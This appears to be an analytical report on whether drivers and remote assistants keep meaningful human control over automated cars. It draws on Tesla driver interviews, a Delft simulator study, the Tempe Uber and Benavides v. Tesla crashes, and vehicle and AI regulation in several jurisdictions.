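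| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings: 17. Less alert on highways: 7. Depends on the system: 26 |
| Ready to correct the car | Ready at the wheel: 19. Ready at the pedals: 10. Depends on the system: 28 |
| Responsibility | Accept that they must stay in control and are responsible: 19 |

The figure of 39 is probably too high. Interviewers asked whether drivers kept their "hands on the steering wheel", so a plain yes does not show that they used both hands.

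Many drivers were vigilant with Full Self-Driving Beta, which they considered riskier, and relaxed with Autopilot on the highway. One no longer paid full attention on familiar roads. Others rested a hand on the wheel so that its weight would register on the steering-wheel sensor, or jiggled the wheel when a reminder appeared. The sensor is a poor test of human control because it measures force on the wheel, which a driver can apply while looking away from the road.

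Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies the conditions for meaningful human control. The interviews support this conclusion more strongly for tracing than for tracking. Drivers generally knew the rules and accepted responsibility, but they became less ready to act as their confidence grew. Most of them would have passed a questionnaire that covered only knowledge and responsibility.

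To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for remarks about four safety features. They judged whether each feature had worked as Tesla describes it and whether the driver felt safe. For lane-departure avoidance and blind-spot monitoring, more than 80% of the remarks were positive on both counts. Some drivers credited automatic emergency braking and collision warnings with preventing a crash, while others described "phantom braking" for obstacles that did not exist. This is a narrow test of tracking, because a feature can work exactly as the manufacturer describes and still give a cyclist too little room.

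In this analysis, no driver felt safe when a feature failed. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same interviews, had different results. It compared the car's behaviour with what the driver wanted instead of with Tesla's description.

| What drivers reported | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
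| Felt safe while it braked | 19 | 7 |
| Felt safe while it changed lanes | 9 | 4 |
| Felt safe while it kept its lane | 11 | 0 |
| Felt safe while it accelerated | 2 | 2 |
| Felt unsafe during any of these | 0 | 37 |

In 13 of the 54 cases in which drivers felt safe, the car had not done what they wanted. Some drivers assumed that the car's choice was better than their own. Another kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking, and felt very safe because of it. This driver's confidence is much closer to control than the others', but a survey about feeling safe would not distinguish between them.

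All 37 reports of feeling unsafe involved unwanted behaviour, so discomfort may be a more reliable sign of a problem than comfort is of its absence. However, the match is perfect partly because the researchers inferred what drivers felt and what they wanted from the same remarks. A complaint about late braking, for example, usually expresses both.

### Silent failures in a simulator

Interviews cannot establish how a driver would have reacted to a particular mistake. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) staged such mistakes for 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 from the student and research community at Delft. The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower vehicles on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. The car kept to 50 km/h, and the drivers could only steer. On every automated run, the car's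 planned path led into a motorcycle that the system had supposedly failed to detect, and no alarm sounded.

The drivers completed four runs with each of two kinds of steering. In shared steering, the driver and the automation turned the wheel at the same time, and the driver could feel the automation's force. In traded steering, the automation stopped steering when the driver applied more than 0.2 newton metres of torque, and gradually resumed once the driver's torque had stayed below that level for more than a second.

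The table gives the differences in standard deviations, which measure how much the results typically vary.

| Measure | Shared steering compared with traded | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 1.33 shorter | < 0.001 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | 0.35 longer | 0.03 |
| Strongest steering torque | 0.57 lower | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | 1.37 higher | < 0.001 |
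| Conflict between the driver's and the car's steering | No clear difference | 0.42 |

Shared steering seems to have kept the drivers more involved, but the researchers detected reactions differently in the two modes. With shared steering, a reaction began when the driver's torque conflicted with the car's, and with traded steering it began when authority passed to the driver. This could explain part of the large difference in reaction time. Time to collision is a fairer comparison because it was defined the same way in both modes, and shared steering's advantage on that measure was much smaller.

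After each run, drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control and whether the car understood their intentions. George and colleagues had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour. The data supported only one of them, that drivers felt less understood the more their steering conflicted with the car's (slope −0.34, p = 0.001).

The car, however, followed a path recorded in advance and did not adapt to the driver. The drivers' sense of being understood therefore came from how well the steering happened to fit their expectations. A manufacturer could raise this rating by tuning the steering wheel, without making the car more responsive to the driver's reasons.

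The researchers also expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). This result is less secure than the one about steering conflict. If none of the 15 predicted links existed and the tests were independent, at least one p-value this low would still turn up about one time in five.

Complacency may explain why drivers who feel more in control react later, since they may watch less closely. George and colleagues doubt this because shared steering produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control. Complacency is still possible, though, because the slope describes differences between runs after allowing for the type of steering. Shared steering could make everyone faster while the drivers who felt more in control in each mode still reacted later. The researchers also suggest that a late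 reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control than a small early one.

Whatever the cause, felt control and effective control can differ. Ratings of responsibility were also fairly high in both modes. The drivers had been told they had to intervene, and they apparently accepted this regardless of how well the steering helped them do so.

Like the take-over studies, the experiment probably overstates how well human supervisors perform, because its drivers were warned that the system might cause collisions and then encountered eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving.

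### Questions for a driver and a remote assistant

These theories and experiments suggest six questions that can help distinguish genuine control from nominal control. The answers below are for a driver supervising a Level 2 car and an assistant advising a driverless one.

| Question | Supervising driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Can the person tell that something is wrong? | Not always, because a failing system may give no alert | Usually only if the software requests help |
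| Do they know what the car will do with their input? | Mostly, for the brake and steering wheel | Not always, because the car may use or reject advice |
| Do they have time to act? | For slow mistakes, but often not for sudden ones at speed | If the car is waiting, but not in an emergency |
| Does stepping in usually improve the outcome? | Probably for obvious mistakes, but nobody can say how often overall | Unknown without the companies' data |
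| Can they stay attentive, with aims that fit the role? | Less and less as the car becomes more reliable | Depends on workload and on what the company rewards |
| Do they know what they are deciding, and can others trace it later? | They know they are responsible, but a record of the trip may not show what they noticed | Companies keep logs, but a narrow question can hide what is at stake |

Testers should ask these questions separately for each situation, rather than once for each driver, because the same driver can have genuine control over a mistake that develops slowly and only nominal control over a sudden one.

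In the Austin school-bus incident of 12 January 2026, the remote assistant would pass the question about time but perhaps not the last question. An assistant who thinks the task is to label an image may not realise that the answer decides whether the car drives past the bus. An investigator could use the log to trace the decision back to the assistant, so the backward link works, but the forward link may be missing.

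### Setting a pass mark

None of these tests comes with a threshold. A regulator could derive one for supervising drivers from the number of dangerous mistakes it is willing to let through. If a car makes m dangerous mistakes per kilometre and the limit for uncaught ones is L, the driver must catch at least this share of them:

c = 1 − L / m

Suppose the limit is one uncaught mistake per million kilometres. If the car makes a mistake every 10,000 km, its driver must catch 99% of them. If it makes one every 100,000 km, 90% is enough. The pass mark therefore depends on the car as well as the driver, and a driver who passes with one software version may fail with another.

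Showing that drivers meet a required catch rate would take many hours of driving. To establish a rate of 99% with 95% confidence, testers would need about 300 staged failures without a miss. If they staged one failure every ten hours, so that drivers had time to relax, this would take 3,000 hours. A rate of 90% would require only 29 failures without a miss, or 290 hours. Testers could spread the hours over many drivers, but the result would then describe the average driver, and they could overlook a minority who rarely react in time.

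The measurements also need validation. George and colleagues say they did not validate most of their behavioural measures as indicators of how much control drivers feel. When two of the researchers independently coded the drivers' written comments, they initially agreed on only 38 of 57 factors. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding recorded vehicle data to interviews and having a second person check the coding. A more demanding test would be to follow drivers afterwards and see whether those with good scores correct more of their cars' mistakes on the road.

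Remote assistants are easier to test realistically, because a company can mix recorded scenes with known answers into their ordinary work. George and colleagues suggest using experiments like theirs to assess remote operators. They warn that if the automation is badly designed, the results will mainly measure how well people cope with it. For the school bus, testers could show the same footage to two groups of assistants, asking one whether the signals are active and the other whether it is lawful and safe to pass. If the second group makes far fewer mistakes, the company should change the question before retraining the assistants.

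## Who is responsible and what the law asks of them

Courts and legislators rarely use tests like these. After a crash, they have to decide who pays and who, if anyone, is punished, and whoever they hold responsible may have had little control. Two American cases show how officials and juries have divided the blame between the person at the wheel and the company that built the system.

### The crash in Tempe

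NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds before an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018, using data from the car.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | The classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" |
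| 2.6 s | The software classified her as a bicycle, first stationary, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | It saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | It predicted a bicycle in its path, could no longer steer around it, and held back its brakes for one second |
| 0.2 s | It sounded an alarm and began to slow down gently |
| 0.02 s | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, took the wheel |

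Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also could not treat a pedestrian outside a crosswalk as someone who might intend to cross. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally encountered people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had introduced the one-second delay to stop false alarms from causing violent braking. Vasquez received no alert when the delay began. Once it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent a collision, not just to make one less severe. If the car had reached Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared the instant the emergency began, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph instead of 39. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking system to avoid possible radar interference.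 Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or reduced its severity.

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Drivers supervising at Level 2 take an average of 2.14 seconds to take over, which is close to the lower end of that range, so an attentive operator would have had a good chance of preventing the crash but might still have failed.

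The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It also found that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The agency investigates safety and does not assign blame, so its finding of probable cause is not a verdict on Vasquez.

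Sheila Polk, the attorney for a neighbouring county, reviewed the case because the local prosecutor's office had previously worked with Uber. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company but did not explain why. In 2020, prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez, with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, so no court publicly divided the fault between the company and its operator.

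*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That would be a strong defence for an operator who was watching the road and heard an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but it is weaker for Vasquez, who could have seen Herzberg well before the alarm.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Level 2 system Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

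The pre-trial facts in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) count against both McGee and Tesla. McGee acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which gave him about 11 seconds at his speed. He had pressed the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit while the car kept steering. He knew it was his job to stop at signs, but testified that he expected the car to brake for a parked vehicle.

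The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave no audible warning and did not brake. According to Tesla's manual, drivers should use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, yet the software let McGee use it here. In three months of ownership, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often responded by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and continuing with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

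In August 2025 a jury held Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) gives the driver's share as 67%. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The driver, McGee, was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

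Tesla (2025), in its motion against the verdict, argues that McGee was the sole cause, that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that no other car would have stopped while its driver was pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs had named three missing features: software limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) replies that these were not standard in 2019, and that under Florida law a product is judged by the knowledge available when it was made. It adds that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions.

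That reply is more convincing about braking than about limits on where Autopilot works. The software already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it could distinguish some types of road, and Tesla's own manual said where drivers should not use the steering feature. It is less certain that a restriction would have prevented this crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee could still have accelerated, and that his phone might have distracted him even without Autopilot.

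Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026, so the division of fault and the damages are not final.

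### The moral crumple zone

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses this as a metaphor for what can happen after an automated system fails. The nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France flight 447. The term applies only when the blamed operator had limited control over what went wrong.

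The Tempe crash partly fits this pattern. Vasquez was the only person convicted, although other people had decided to delay the braking, switch off Volvo's system and leave one operator alone in the car. But she did have some control, and she gave it up to watch a show. Her conviction can therefore be fair while the overall result is unfair, because nobody faced comparable consequences for the decisions that made her inattention so dangerous.

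Benavides fits Elish's idea less well. McGee had far more control than the idea assumes, since his foot was on the accelerator and he had a long, clear view, and the company was also blamed. *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) quotes the judge's view that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The civil jury could then assign percentages of fault, whereas a criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty.

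Tesla has successfully blamed the driver before. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that the jury in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash cleared the company after hearing that the driver had been drinking. A clearer example of a moral crumple zone would be an attentive driver being convicted because a supervised car swerved too suddenly for anyone to correct it.

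Opacity played little part in either case, because both cars produced readable intermediate results. In Tempe, investigators could list each classification and predicted path and identify the design choice behind the error. A pure end-to-end model would have given them only camera images and a planned path. They could still have discovered the missing second operator, the unwatched recordings and any braking delay added outside the network. Opacity therefore makes it harder to trace a crash to the people who shaped the model, but investigators can still find the company's decisions about supervision and the rest of the system.

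### Rules for cars that still need a driver

The United Nations' vehicle regulations are the basis for approving cars in the European Union, Britain, Japan and many other countries, though not in the United States. Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers driver assistance at Level 2. The driver remains responsible for driving, and the car has to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings, and stop if the driver does not respond. Manufacturers also have to make the system lock out drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention until the car is next started, a rule aimed at behaviour such as McGee's.

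Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. It has been in force since January 2021, and an amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. The driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. Except in a severe failure, the car must wait at least ten seconds after its request before it begins an emergency stop. Ten seconds falls between the warning times that led to the safest take-overs in experiments and those that gave drivers the best awareness.

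Regulation 157 also sets measurable limits. For example, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle that cuts in visibly ahead of it if the time to collision, at the moment the vehicle enters the lane, is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. If the other vehicle is 50 km/h slower, the limit is about 1.5 seconds. Manufacturers can meet it with hand-written rules or a learned model, and they don't have to explain how the model decides. The car must record when the system was on and when it asked the driver to take over. After a crash, this helps to establish who was supposed to be driving, but not why the car acted as it did.

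### Rules for cars without a driver

German law comes closest to requiring a human decision when it matters. Since July 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 cars in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" is available. The supervisor must be a natural person who can switch the system off remotely and approve manoeuvres, but does not have to watch every car continuously.

Suppose a van blocks the lane and the car could continue only by illegally crossing a solid line. The German rules require the car to put itself in a safe state, suggest a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to assess it. The supervisor decides whether to allow it, but the car must refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people. A named person takes responsibility for breaking the rule, which addresses the objection that designers should not write such exceptions themselves. The weakness, as with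 remote assistance in Austin, is that the supervisor depends on the car to recognise the problem and present it correctly.

German law divides responsibility among the supervisor, the vehicle's registered keeper and the manufacturer. The keeper is liable for injuries without proof of fault and must insure the supervisor as well. The manufacturer must assess the risks and show the authorities that the system is safe.

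Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives companies more responsibility. A car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. The government must set safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for keeping the car up to the required standard, including after software changes. If nobody inside has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator must detect and respond to problems during the journey.

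A person who has to be ready to take over is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but loses that immunity if they don't respond in time to a request to take over. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold safety information or give false information. These provisions move the criminal risk away from the person in the seat, which should make a moral crumple zone less likely. But most of the scheme depends on further regulations, and the government didn't plan to have it fully working until the second half of 2027.

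A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems would cover cars at Levels 3 and above. It would require a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Manufacturers would also need a safety management system and have to report problems after approval. A UN working party endorsed the draft in January 2026 and sent it to the main forum for a vote in June. UN regulations normally take about six months to enter into force after adoption, so this one could not yet be used to approve cars in late 2026.

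### American rules and remote staff

The United States has no equivalent approval before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. In 2019 the NTSB criticised a federal policy under which safety self-assessments were voluntary and the regulator did not evaluate those it received. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 held testing permits in California. Since 2021, companies have had to report certain crashes, but the regulator receives these reports after the harm has happened. No federal safety standard sets qualifications, workloads or response times for remote assistants.

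California has more control because companies need its permission to test or operate driverless cars. Its testing rules require a communication link with a remote operator who monitors the car and holds the right class of driving licence. Its Department of Motor Vehicles rewrote its regulations in 2026, adding training and qualification requirements for remote drivers and assistants. Under a separate state law that took effect in July 2026, police can issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Emergency officials can also tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to do so within two minutes.

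These powers don't require anyone to understand the driving model. They are useful for a blocked fire station or a flooded road. California's ban on Waymo's driverless freeway trips in November 2026 was a similar intervention. But these powers give officials little influence over how a car weighs a cyclist's safety against a passenger's time.

### Why the EU's oversight article stops short of cars

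Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to defining meaningful human control. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The Act entered into force in August 2024. It might seem obvious that Article 14 covers automated cars.

But Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older safety laws, including vehicles that need type approval, from most of the Act. Article 14 therefore does not apply directly to a car's driving software. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, including human oversight. It could adapt them to driving, for example by requiring a remote operator instead of a person who can interpret each output. Until it does, a carmaker does not breach Article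 14 by using a model nobody can interpret. The Act treats AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic differently, listing it separately as high-risk.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, addresses opacity more directly. It treats software as a product. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity. This makes opacity a legal risk for the manufacturer, but the directive does not require anyone to make the model readable.

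| Rules | Who must be able to intervene | Explanation of decisions | Proof of safety | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 | The driver, at any time | None | Tests and an audit | Mainly the driver, under national law |
| UN Regulation 157 | The driver, on request | None, but a record of who was in charge | Tests and an audit | Depends on national law |
| German Level 4 law | The technical supervisor | None, but stored data | Risk assessment and approval | The keeper and their insurer, without proof of fault |
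| UK Act of 2024 | A person in the car or a licensed operator, depending on the system | None, but a duty to supply safety information | Authorisation, with details still to come | The authorised company and the operator; an insurer pays victims first |
| UN draft on automated driving | Depends on the system | None, but reports of problems | A full safety case | Depends on national law |
| US federal rules | Nobody outside the car | None, but crash reports | Self-certification | The manufacturer, through recalls; state courts decide on damages |
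| California | A remote operator during driverless testing | None, but incident data | Evidence for a permit | The permit holder |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A human overseer, but not directly for cars | The overseer must be able to interpret the output | Not directly for cars | Other laws decide |

None of the vehicle rules in the table bans end-to-end models or sets a stricter standard of human control for them. Most regulate what the car does and how the company manages risk. This is reasonable for safety, since a hand-written planner can also be dangerous, but it lets a company comply without being able to explain why its car made a particular manoeuvre.

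### Whether a liable party is enough

Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025) argue in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* that current deployment falls short of meaningful control. They draw on a workshop with 11 experts from universities, research institutes, industry and government. The experts agreed that drivers at Levels 2 and 3 often misunderstand their role, trust the system too much, or don't know which mode the car is in. They also found the law vague about who is responsible when the car is driving but needs a person to step in.

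The workshop's central point about the law is that naming a liable person is different from finding who is really responsible. If a statute makes a distracted driver answer for every failure, the manufacturer may have too little reason to fix the design, and the problem can continue. Calvert and Zgonnikov therefore want regulators to keep assessing drivers after they get their licences and to reassess cars when software updates change their behaviour. They also want cars to have backups for human as well as technical failure.

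This is expert opinion and does not measure how often control fails. The paper also describes Level 3 drivers as supervisors who must remain vigilant at all times, although Regulation 157 lets them look away until the car signals them to take over. Its case is strongest at Level 2, where the Tesla interviews and the take-over studies support it, and weakest for driverless cars, which have no driver to misunderstand the task.

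Defenders of the current approach can answer that clear liability is enough for driverless cars. If the company or its insurer always pays, an injured cyclist need not prove what happened inside a neural network, and the company has a financial reason to prevent the next crash. The company can work out whether a readable planner, more testing or a remote supervisor is the cheapest way to do that, while a legislator who prescribed one of these might choose badly.

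The financial incentive depends on how much of the harm the company expects to pay for. A safety measure is worth buying, from a purely financial point of view, if its cost is less than

reduction in the chance of a crash × company's share × total harm

Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, or 33% of about $129 million. A company that expected to pay for only a third of the harm would have only a third of the incentive to prevent it. Punitive damages raise Tesla's total to $243 million, nearly twice the full compensation, but companies cannot plan around an award that varies so much and may not survive an appeal. Making the company fully liable to victims, whatever the driver did, would give it a steadier incentive, although drivers would then have less financial reason to pay attention.

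Compensating everyone who is injured does not address dangerous driving that injures no one. When Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses without hitting anyone, the pressure to change came from citations, investigations and a recall. Compensation also does not determine how much risk a company may impose on cyclists to save its passengers time. Clear liability can settle who pays after a crash, but someone still needs the authority to set limits beforehand and the knowledge to check that the car follows them.
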